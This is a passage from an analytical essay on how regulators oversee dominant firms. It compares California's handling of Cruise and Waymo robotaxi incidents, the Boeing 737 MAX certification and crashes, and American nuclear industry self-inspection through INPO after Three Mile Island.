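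- The CPUC settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).
- Federal prosecutors took a criminal fine of $500,000 that November and agreed to defer prosecution for three years, on condition that Cruise ran a safety compliance program and reported on it every year.

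The penalties total about $2.1 million, less than GM was spending on Cruise each day in 2024. The suspension hurt Cruise far more because it stopped the company from carrying passengers in driverless cars in its home city or expanding there.

Waymo's presence didn't help expose the dragging, because a company can't see a rival's crash data. Competition may even have made Cruise less open. The DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices on the morning after the crash to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco, where the two companies were competing for passengers. But Waymo's presence did make the suspension less disruptive, because the public could still hail a driverless car. And if the rough estimate from the IIHS data is right, Cruise's cars crashed at least as often as human drivers, so taking them off the road probably didn't reduce safety. The DMV's stated reasons concerned only Cruise,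 so there is no evidence that either point influenced its decision.

### Waymo and the freeways

On May 18, 2026, some Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways, and the DMV imposed restrictions. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the cars had passed ramp-closure signs. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over this risk (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

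The recall did not solve the problem. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. In one of the November incidents, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. On Interstate 280, a nearby driver filmed another Waymo trying to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries.

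On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers testing as well as paid rides (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). It will stay in force until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The DMV announced the order on November 17. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). This was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

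Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two more recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed with new software. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no final fix for that problem, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

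So California can discipline a dominant operator quickly. The DMV took 22 days to act against Cruise, partly because Cruise withheld information from it, and it restricted Waymo within about a week of the November incidents. The response to Waymo looks slower if counted from May, when the DMV first learned that Waymo's cars drove into construction zones. The first restrictions and fixes failed, and the cars exposed workers to the same hazard six months later.

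Waymo also got a milder penalty than Cruise, since its cars could keep serving city streets. That isn't evidence of favoritism, because Waymo's cars had hurt nobody and the DMV did not accuse the company of hiding anything. The DMV has not yet had a reason to take all of Waymo's cars off the road, which would leave passengers with no comparable driverless service.

### Crashes, near misses and trade secrets

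Officials could see Waymo's mistakes partly because they happened in front of the highway patrol. They would have learned less from formal reporting. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that cause injury or property damage while a self-driving system is in use or shortly after. A revision in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and exempted those with no injury and less than $1,000 of damage. The longer deadline would not have mattered in Cruise's case, because its first report was prompt but false. The federal order would not have covered any of Waymo's eleven closed-lane incidents, because the cars didn't hit anything. The count became public because Waymo had to explain its recall.

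The federal order doesn't collect mileage either, so outsiders depend on companies to publish it.

California's rules go further. According to *Robotaxis can break traffic laws without fines under new California rules*, since July 1, 2026, companies have had to report incidents to the state within 72 hours, or 24 hours for priority cases. Police can send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. The notices carry no fine, but the DMV can restrict or revoke the permit of a company that doesn't fix the problem. *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* adds that companies must update their safety plans every year.

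Regulators can't always publish the documents they hold. In January 2022 Waymo sued the DMV to stop it from releasing parts of the company's permit application in response to a request under the state's public records law. The disputed passages described how the cars handled difficult streets and how the company responded to emergencies and analyzed collisions. Waymo argued that they were trade secrets that competitors could exploit, and a Sacramento judge sided with the company in February.

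The DMV kept the unredacted version, so the redactions didn't weaken its oversight. Researchers and rivals couldn't check what was removed. Waymo had a fair point that rivals might copy its work, and that a company may tell regulators less if disclosure harms it too much. But the public should want every company to copy what others know about handling emergencies. Nobody has shown that the NTSB's public report on the Tempe crash discouraged safety work.

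### What a regulator loses when there is only one

A strong rival to Waymo would be most useful when officials have to judge what is possible. Waymo has been trying since at least May to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, without success. The DMV can't easily tell whether the problem is hard for any company or whether Waymo has neglected it. If another company's cars avoided closed lanes on the same freeways, officials would know it could be done. Without that comparison, they have to ask Waymo. They can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, but human driving is a poor guide to what software can do.

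The second thing regulators lose is a replacement for a suspended company. If officials suspended Waymo and its passengers went by ordinary car instead, there would be about 31 more injury crashes for every 10 million miles, according to Waymo's own figures. The better the dominant company's safety record, the more harm a suspension would do, and the more reason a conscientious official has to overlook a fault. An equally safe rival with enough cars to carry those passengers would remove that reason.

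Reason's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways. Is That Really Safer?* similarly argues that the freeway order reflects regulators' attention to the risks of driverless cars and neglect of the risks of delaying them. That argument would have force against a citywide suspension, but it is weak here because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and so can't show that its cars are safer there.

Each company's cars also run nearly the same software. Walker Smith and Wansley observe in *Regulating Robotaxis* (*Southern California Law Review*, 2026) that in a sense every robotaxi in a fleet has the same driver. A fault in one car is usually a fault in all of them, and a city with a single operator would have no other kind of robotaxi on the road while the company fixed it.

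### The monopoly argument and its remedies

Walker Smith and Wansley are mainly worried about power over passengers. They expect robotaxis to be a concentrated business, because a larger fleet spreads its costs over more rides and can pick people up sooner, which attracts more riders. Uber and Lyft already provide most American ride-hailing, but they can't abuse that position much because their customers can take a taxi, a bus or their own car. If robotaxis are cheap enough to drive those alternatives out of business, nothing will restrain whoever owns the fleet. Waymo already had 22% of ride-hailing trips within San Francisco in late 2025.

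They propose that regulators act before this happens, while the industry has few users to defend it. They would let any qualified company enter and ban contracts that lock in customers or partners. Riders would be able to reach competing networks in one place. If one company still dominated, regulators would require transparent fares that don't depend on who the rider is. Eventually, companies would also have to keep enough cars, individually or together, to serve the public in an emergency.

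They also argue that competition could improve safety. Companies that develop driving systems independently make different mistakes, so a car that combined two of these systems might be safer than a car with only one. Rivals would have to agree to combine their systems, or a regulator would have to make them.

Walker Smith and Wansley's forecast may not come true. Even at its strongest, Waymo carried under a quarter of San Francisco's ride-hailing trips, and most Americans own a car. Tesla and Zoox are also in the market and are well funded. It is also not obvious that many small operators would be easier to control. Walker Smith and Wansley note that officials find it easier to regulate a few fleet owners than millions of drivers, and part of that advantage comes from the small number of owners.

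Open entry would do little about the main barrier, which is the time and money it takes to develop a robotaxi. The companies that left the business ran out of money or patience, and permits were rarely the problem. Open entry would still be worth having, because without it a state could add a regulatory delay to the time development already takes, leaving the first company without competitors for longer. But it has to come with a real safety test, since adding a competitor does not ensure safety, as the Cruise case shows.

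With one-stop access, whoever runs the shared app could become the new bottleneck. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) reports that Uber has been pushing for laws that require networks to mix robotaxis with human drivers, because it wants to stop Waymo from getting too far ahead. Such laws would have the benefit of keeping human drivers available if officials had to suspend a robotaxi company, but they would also protect Uber, the largest ride-hailing company in the country.

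The emergency requirement could weaken the regulator, because a city that counts on one company's cars for an evacuation will find it harder to ground them. Small entrants will also find it harder than large companies to pay for spare cars. The proposal lets companies meet the duty jointly, which helps with the cost but doesn't make the city less dependent on their cars.

None of these remedies would have revealed to the DMV that a Cruise car had dragged a woman underneath it. Walker Smith and Wansley note that, unless the law requires otherwise, robotaxi companies generally decide which driving data to keep and may do so strategically. A rule requiring companies to preserve the full record of every serious incident and hand it over immediately, along with data on mileage and near misses, would address that problem directly. Compliance would cost a dominant company very little, and a regulator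 could impose the rule without waiting for a rival to appear.

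## The Boeing 737 MAX: oversight of one of two large aircraft makers

For about two years, California's regulators have had little to compare Waymo with. Regulators of large airliners have been in a similar position since 1997, when Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, leaving Europe's Airbus as its only serious rival. China's COMAC has had a large airliner in service since 2023, but it sells mainly to Chinese airlines, and the Chinese state helps pay for long delays.

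### What it takes to sell an airliner

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which rules apply, and the manufacturer then shows that the design meets them through engineering analysis, ground tests and a long series of test flights. The rules are strictest where a failure would do the most harm. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and any combination of failures that could cause one should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, and foreign regulators must accept the design before their airlines can fly it.

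A company with an approved design can take a shorter route by applying for an amended certificate for a modified version, and the parts it hasn't changed much may go on meeting older standards. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites an analyst's estimates from 2011, when Boeing was deciding how to replace its best-selling 737, that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and a 737 with new engines about $3 billion. A newcomer has no old design to update, so it has to pay the higher price and wait longer.

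### Bombardier's C Series

Bombardier, a Canadian maker of trains and smaller aircraft, launched an airliner called the C Series in 2008. The new design carried roughly 100 to 150 passengers and competed with the smallest Boeing and Airbus models. An engine failure in 2014 grounded the test aircraft for more than three months. By the time the C Series first carried passengers in 2016, over two years late, it had cost about $5.4 billion, some $2 billion over budget. If Bombardier had spent that money evenly over the eight years, the total including an 8% annual cost of capital would have been about $7.2 billion by then.

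Bombardier ran short of money before then. In 2015 Airbus declined its offer of a stake, and the province of Quebec put in $1 billion. In 2017 Boeing complained to the American government that Bombardier was selling subsidized aircraft below cost, and the Commerce Department proposed duties of almost 300%. That October Airbus agreed to take just over half of the program without paying any cash. Three months after the deal, an independent American trade commission rejected Boeing's complaint. Airbus renamed the aircraft the A220 and bought the rest of Bombardier's share in 2020 for $591 million. Airlines have ordered more than 900 A220s.

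The C Series is the clearest case so far of a long wait transferring a good product to a richer owner. Regulators had approved the aircraft, airlines liked it, and it sold well once Airbus owned it. The threatened duties also contributed by closing off Bombardier's most important market, as did the deep discounts its larger rivals could offer. Still, a company with more money could have waited three months for the trade ruling.

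### Why Boeing updated an old design

The C Series, which used a new type of fuel-efficient engine, also helped start the race that produced the 737 MAX. Partly in response to the C Series, Airbus announced in December 2010 that it would fit new engines to its A320. Airbus said the new version, the A320neo, would use up to 15% less fuel.

Boeing first planned to respond with a new aircraft toward the end of the decade. In January 2011 the head of its airliner business told employees that it was hard to make a business case for putting new engines on the 737. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that American was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft and committed to 100 737s with new engines, a model Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched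 it in August as the 737 MAX. By the time the FAA approved the MAX in March 2017, 83 customers had ordered more than 3,600.

### The software and what Boeing told people about it

The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines farther forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can cause a stall, where the wings lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving a surface on the tail. The MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

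An example with invented numbers shows the benefit of a second sensor. Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and a fleet of 4,000 aircraft flies 12 million hours a year. Software that relies on one sensor will receive about 120 false readings a year. If it acts only when two independent sensors agree, and a false activation requires both to fail in the same hour, it will act on false readings about once in 800 years.

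The rule against single failures applies only to failures that could be catastrophic, and Boeing didn't classify MCAS failures that way. It assumed pilots would recognize a false activation and correct it quickly, and FAA guidance allows four seconds for this. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots about this, and the rules did not require it to.

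Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to fly the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA had required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so the cuts would have totaled at least $200 million, or almost $400 million if it had used every option. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

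In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail surface further at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told investigators that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

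### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the tail controls, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance notes left out this step. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

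Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway tail control. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after takeoff, and all 157 people on board died. The two crashes killed 346 people in a model that had been in service for less than two years.

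China grounded the MAX first, followed by the European Union, Canada and others. The FAA grounded it on March 13, 2019, and let it fly again in November 2020. By then, MCAS compared both sensors and could no longer activate repeatedly, and pilots trained for it in a simulator. None of these changes required new technology. By January 2020, Boeing estimated that the crashes would cost it nearly $19 billion, far more than the roughly $7 billion it had saved by not designing a new aircraft.

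### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

American aircraft makers do much of the FAA's checking themselves. The FAA authorizes some of a company's employees, whom the company still pays, to certify on the agency's behalf that designs and aircraft meet the rules. This system, called delegated oversight, exists because the FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to check every part of a modern airliner, and the people who know a new design best usually work for the company that made it. In 2005 the FAA gave manufacturers more control over the program.

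The House investigation, which Democratic staff conducted over 18 months, found four occasions when Boeing's authorized representatives failed to act in the FAA's interests on the MAX. In 2013, one agreed to a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system. At least four knew about the test pilot's slow reaction, and none reported it to the FAA. In 2016, a representative raised the danger of faulty sensors with colleagues at Boeing. They dismissed it, and the representative did not tell the FAA. Another agreed to delay repairing a cockpit alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors gave different readings. Boeing had discovered in 2017 that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet, and planned to fix it in 2020.

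In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employee representatives who replied said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a draft 2020 survey of the FAA's aircraft certification staff, 56% said outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

The committee called this regulatory capture. The evidence on MCAS fits Callander and Li's honest regulator equally well, because the FAA had only Boeing's account to rely on. But the committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists' objections to a Boeing design, including one about lightning protection on the 787. Those cases are much stronger evidence of capture, because the FAA had other advice and chose not to follow it.

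A panel appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was basically sound, and aviation had become much safer while the FAA was using it. Congress kept delegation but passed a law in December 2020 that makes companies disclose more about safety-critical systems, requires the FAA to approve individual representatives, and penalizes managers who pressure them.

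### What happened after the MAX returned

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Workers had left out the four bolts meant to hold it in place. Nobody died. According to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*, the FAA then limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. A production cap is a good penalty for a company that the public depends on, because it costs the company money every month while airlines keep the aircraft they already have, though they wait longer for new ones.

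The limit has since eased. Output in June was between 42 and 47 aircraft a month (Corry 2026, *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate*). Boeing now has trouble holding the higher rate because it can't make wings fast enough (Airways, *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*). Its chief executive is aiming for 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*). Boeing can't deliver aircraft from a new assembly line until the line passes an FAA audit (Johnsson and Ostrower 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

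The criminal case ended without a trial of the company. The Fifth Circuit appeals court's ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) describes its history. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS, and agreed the same day to defer prosecution. Boeing admitted responsibility. A judge later found that the department had broken the law on victims' rights by not consulting the victims' families first. In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent fraud. ArcaMax reports that Judge Reed O'Connor struck down a replacement deal later that year.

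In the final deal, reached in 2025, the department dropped the charge and Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures; Boeing can choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but concluded that he had no authority to reject it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

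The families appealed, and lost in March 2026. The court ruled that it could no longer consider their challenge to the 2021 agreement because Boeing's breach had already ended the agreement. Their lawyer points out in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had rejected the challenge in 2023 as premature. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Prosecutors charged only one person, a former Boeing pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

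The FAA has given back some of the work it took from Boeing. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued them in alternate weeks, and the FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in both. It returned the task to Boeing in full on July 20, 2026. The comparison was a sensible test, although Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs. It tested whether factories build aircraft correctly, whereas the MAX crashes were caused by flaws in the approved design.

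The FAA has been slower to trust Boeing on design. It approved the smallest version, the MAX 7, on August 3, 2026, after almost a decade of review. The agency did the significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical systems itself or reviewed it directly, and it required Boeing to redesign the engine's anti-ice system (FAA, 2026). *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that the airline may receive its first one as soon as December 14. The MAX 7 first flew in 2018, so its delay has been as long as some drug trials. Boeing could bear the delay because it was selling other versions of the same aircraft, whereas Bombardier had nothing comparable to sell while it waited for the C Series.

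### Did having only two makers prevent a race?

Having only two makers of large airliners has not removed the pressure to hurry. Boeing abandoned its plan for a new aircraft within seven months, after one customer threatened to leave. Any order that one maker loses goes to the other, and an airline that has trained its pilots and mechanics on a new fleet may not come back for decades.

Boeing kept rushing the program after its launch. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room and cut 2,000 work hours from cockpit electronics testing. They rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because the FAA might then have required simulator training. In 2018 a factory supervisor, Ed Pierson, asked the head of the 737 program to stop production over safety problems, but production continued.

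Competition doesn't explain everything that went wrong. Airbus faced the same competition, and the A320neo has had no comparable pair of crashes, partly because the A320 stands higher off the ground, so larger engines fitted under its wings more easily. Competition also didn't keep Boeing from suspending all MAX flights in May 2017, days before the first delivery, because a supplier had found possible defects in engine parts. But that pause lasted less than a week, while requiring simulator training would have put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk.

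A monopolist would probably have kept selling the previous 737, which had a good safety record, and airlines would have burned more fuel. Concentration into a single company might therefore have prevented this race, but it would also have left regulators with no other maker's work to compare with Boeing's.

### Dependence on Boeing

There is strong evidence that the FAA's dependence on Boeing's experts did serious damage. Boeing employed both the people who knew that MCAS could be catastrophic and the people whose job was to tell the FAA.

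It is harder to show that Boeing's importance to American exports made officials lenient. The United States was the last major country to ground the MAX, but the FAA said it was waiting for evidence linking the two crashes, and it acted when it had some. The Commerce Department sided with Boeing against Bombardier, but the trade commission did not. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 enforcement investigations for $12 million and the threat of $24 million more, when Boeing was earning gross profits of over $10 billion a year. The penalty was small next to those profits, but it is weak evidence of special treatment because regulators also fined Cruise lightly, and nobody depended on Cruise.

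Airlines had little power to punish Boeing either. Corry puts Boeing's backlog at 4,870 aircraft, almost nine years of production at 47 a month. Airbus, the only alternative, also has a queue of several years.

The most useful check on the MAX came from regulators abroad, who had long relied on the FAA's judgment of American aircraft but in March 2019 grounded the plane before the FAA did. Some now do more checking of their own. Canada must still approve the MAX 10, the largest version, before WestJet can receive its first one (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*). Even with only two makers, many regulators can check their work, and this may be easier to arrange than a third maker.

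### The safety record and the value of spare money

Flying became much safer under the same two aircraft makers. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of death on commercial flights fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 1.3 million in 1988–1997, one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The last period includes both MAX crashes.

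This is strong evidence that two makers under a partly captured regulator need not produce dangerous aircraft, but it is a weaker argument for concentration. The risk fell by a factor of nearly four over the two decades before the Boeing merger and by a factor of five over roughly the two decades after it, so the merger made no obvious difference to the trend. Much of the improvement came from better pilot training, air traffic control and navigation, and from investigators who publish the cause of each crash so that every maker and airline can learn from it.

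The best evidence that spare money makes aviation safer concerns the airlines. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She modeled an airline's expected accidents per flight as exp(Xβ), where X includes its operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) in the previous year, the length of its flights and where it flies. The estimated coefficient on the margin was −0.97, so a rise of 7.6 percentage points, a typical difference in her data, went with about 7% fewer accidents per flight. For an average airline in the 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights.

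Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, since good management might explain both higher profits and fewer accidents. The effect was larger in this comparison, which suggests that money itself matters. But the estimate is imprecise and varies with airline size. Among the smaller airlines, the same rise in profit went with roughly 14% to 19% fewer accidents, while among the largest it had no clear effect. A later study by Madsen, as summarized by Brigham Young University, found a less simple pattern, however. Among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, accidents were least likely when profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An airline just short of its target may be the most tempted to save money on safety.

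Rose's results resemble those for Texas oil drillers, where extra financial responsibility improved the small companies and made little difference to the large ones. Boeing was never short of money while it developed the MAX. According to the House committee's report, it spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019. One of Rose's explanations for the largest airlines' steadiness is that closer FAA inspection left them less freedom to cut safety spending in a bad year. On the MAX, the FAA left much of that inspection to Boeing.

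## American nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators, like Boeing, do much of their industry's inspecting themselves, but since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they have sent people from one company to inspect another's plants. Their record since then is the strongest evidence that well-funded companies can be careful.

### Why one accident threatened every owner

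On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but they noticed the open valve in time. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote internal warnings about the incident, but nobody passed a clear warning to Three Mile Island.

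The accident at Three Mile Island released very little radiation, but it put every nuclear plant's future in doubt. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, point out that the public can give up nuclear power because power companies can make electricity in other ways. Several European countries chose to do so after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. Large banks are under less pressure than nuclear companies to watch each other, because governments think the economy can't do without them.

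Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other utility executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the industry's recovery, takes its title from that idea.

The Price-Anderson Act also ties the owners together by requiring all of them to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the total at about $660 million. The act also limits what operators owe, so even the richest owner is, in Shavell's terms, judgment-proof against a catastrophe. A careful owner is mainly protecting the future earnings of its own plants.

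### Inspection by rivals

In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO then inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. None of these visitors could work for the company that ran the plant. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more writing up and reviewing its findings.

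INPO then grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president shows the grades only to the chief executives, in a private room. About 40% of plants got a 1, up to half got a 2, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. One chief executive told Rees that seeing the rankings "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs", and called the method "management by embarrassment".

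Poor grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cost utilities money as well as embarrassing them. The utilities insure their plants against damage and lost output through a company they own jointly, which charges less for plants with better grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none has ever tried.

INPO has no legal power, and at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where employees slept on the job, its peer pressure alone failed for more than two years. Its inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984, but follow-up inspections, a stern letter and a private meeting with the owner's executives achieved little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting it, an industry panel that INPO had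 convened condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Utility managers remember this as proof of INPO's influence, but the pressure worked only after the government had closed the plant.

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010, according to Claims Journal (2010). Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study that found fewer unplanned shutdowns after the accident, with the largest improvement at the plants that had performed worst before it. Pressure on the worst plants should produce that pattern. But the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and utilities later gained financial reasons to run their plants steadily, so nobody knows how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

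### What happened when specialists bought the plants

From the late 1990s, many states opened their wholesale electricity markets to competition. About half of American reactors passed from utilities with state-regulated prices to independent producers that sold power at market prices. The industry was also consolidating. Taylor and Wolak report that the number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012, when ten utilities owned more than 70% of capacity. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make more money.

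Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. If unsafe events fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.8 at the others, she would attribute only the extra 0.2 to the sale. She looked at malfunctions that interrupted a reactor's output, fires, the NRC's more serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. All of them fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, even though the sold reactors were producing more electricity, which might have been expected to make unsafe events more common. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

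Hausman's explanation is that a safety problem can close a plant for months, and closure costs an independent owner far more than repairs do. By Taylor and Wolak's figures, a plant sells power at about $55 per megawatt-hour and spends about $15 to make it, so a 1,000-megawatt plant loses nearly $1 million each day it is closed. A regulated utility had less to lose because it could often recover its costs from customers.

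The same incentive can encourage an owner to keep running a plant that should be shut down. Taylor and Wolak note that Texas prices reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. At that price the same plant earns almost $3 million an hour, so delaying a shutdown by one hour earns as much as three ordinary days of operation.

Hausman's measures can show whether smaller problems became less likely, but not whether a catastrophe did. She also thinks the improvement depended on a strict regulator able to close unsafe plants, and that it might not hold for a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has little future profit to protect. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in this kind of research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. That effect was fragile, since it disappeared when they left out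 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year.

The evidence that the new owners did not reduce safety is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved it. The evidence also does not isolate the effect of owner size, because the sales changed who owned a plant, how it earned money, and often how many other reactors its owner had. Still, a larger owner may well learn faster. Taylor and Wolak cite research showing that France, where one company ran many reactors of standard design, reached high efficiency well before the United States did.

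### Grades the public can't see

INPO originally sent its plant reports to the whole industry. The dozens that Rees read were tactful and restrained, because the chief executives were nervous about the reports getting out. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its inspectors wrote more frankly. In 1985 the utilities commissioned a review, and the only recommendation they rejected was to name the best and worst plants publicly.

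NRC inspectors may read INPO's reports at the plant, but rules from 1990 barred them from keeping copies or using the reports as a basis for regulatory action. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found no sign that the NRC was then relying on INPO in place of its own inspections, although in 1982 it had cut back one type of team inspection because INPO was doing similar work. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had also decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. These cases were a small share of the roughly 90 notices it published each year. The public could still read the plants' own reports of individual events, but not the warning that a fault at one plant might exist at others.

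Secrecy has probably made INPO's inspections better, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether plants graded 1 are less likely to have accidents than plants graded 3.

### Davis-Besse

In August 2001, after inspectors found cracks at other plants, the NRC asked the owners of vulnerable reactors to check, by the end of the year, the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. FirstEnergy, the large utility that owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002.

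In March, workers repairing a nozzle found that boric acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, still contained the water. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water quickly and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems. The acid had been corroding the steel for years, and photographs that plant staff took in 2000 show rust-colored deposits on the lid.

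FirstEnergy, INPO and the NRC all missed the problem. FirstEnergy had put off cleaning and inspecting the lid properly, and in 2006 it admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the inspections. INPO's inspectors had visited regularly. The NRC had put the plant in its best performance category shortly before the discovery, and its inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced the decision to let the plant keep running.

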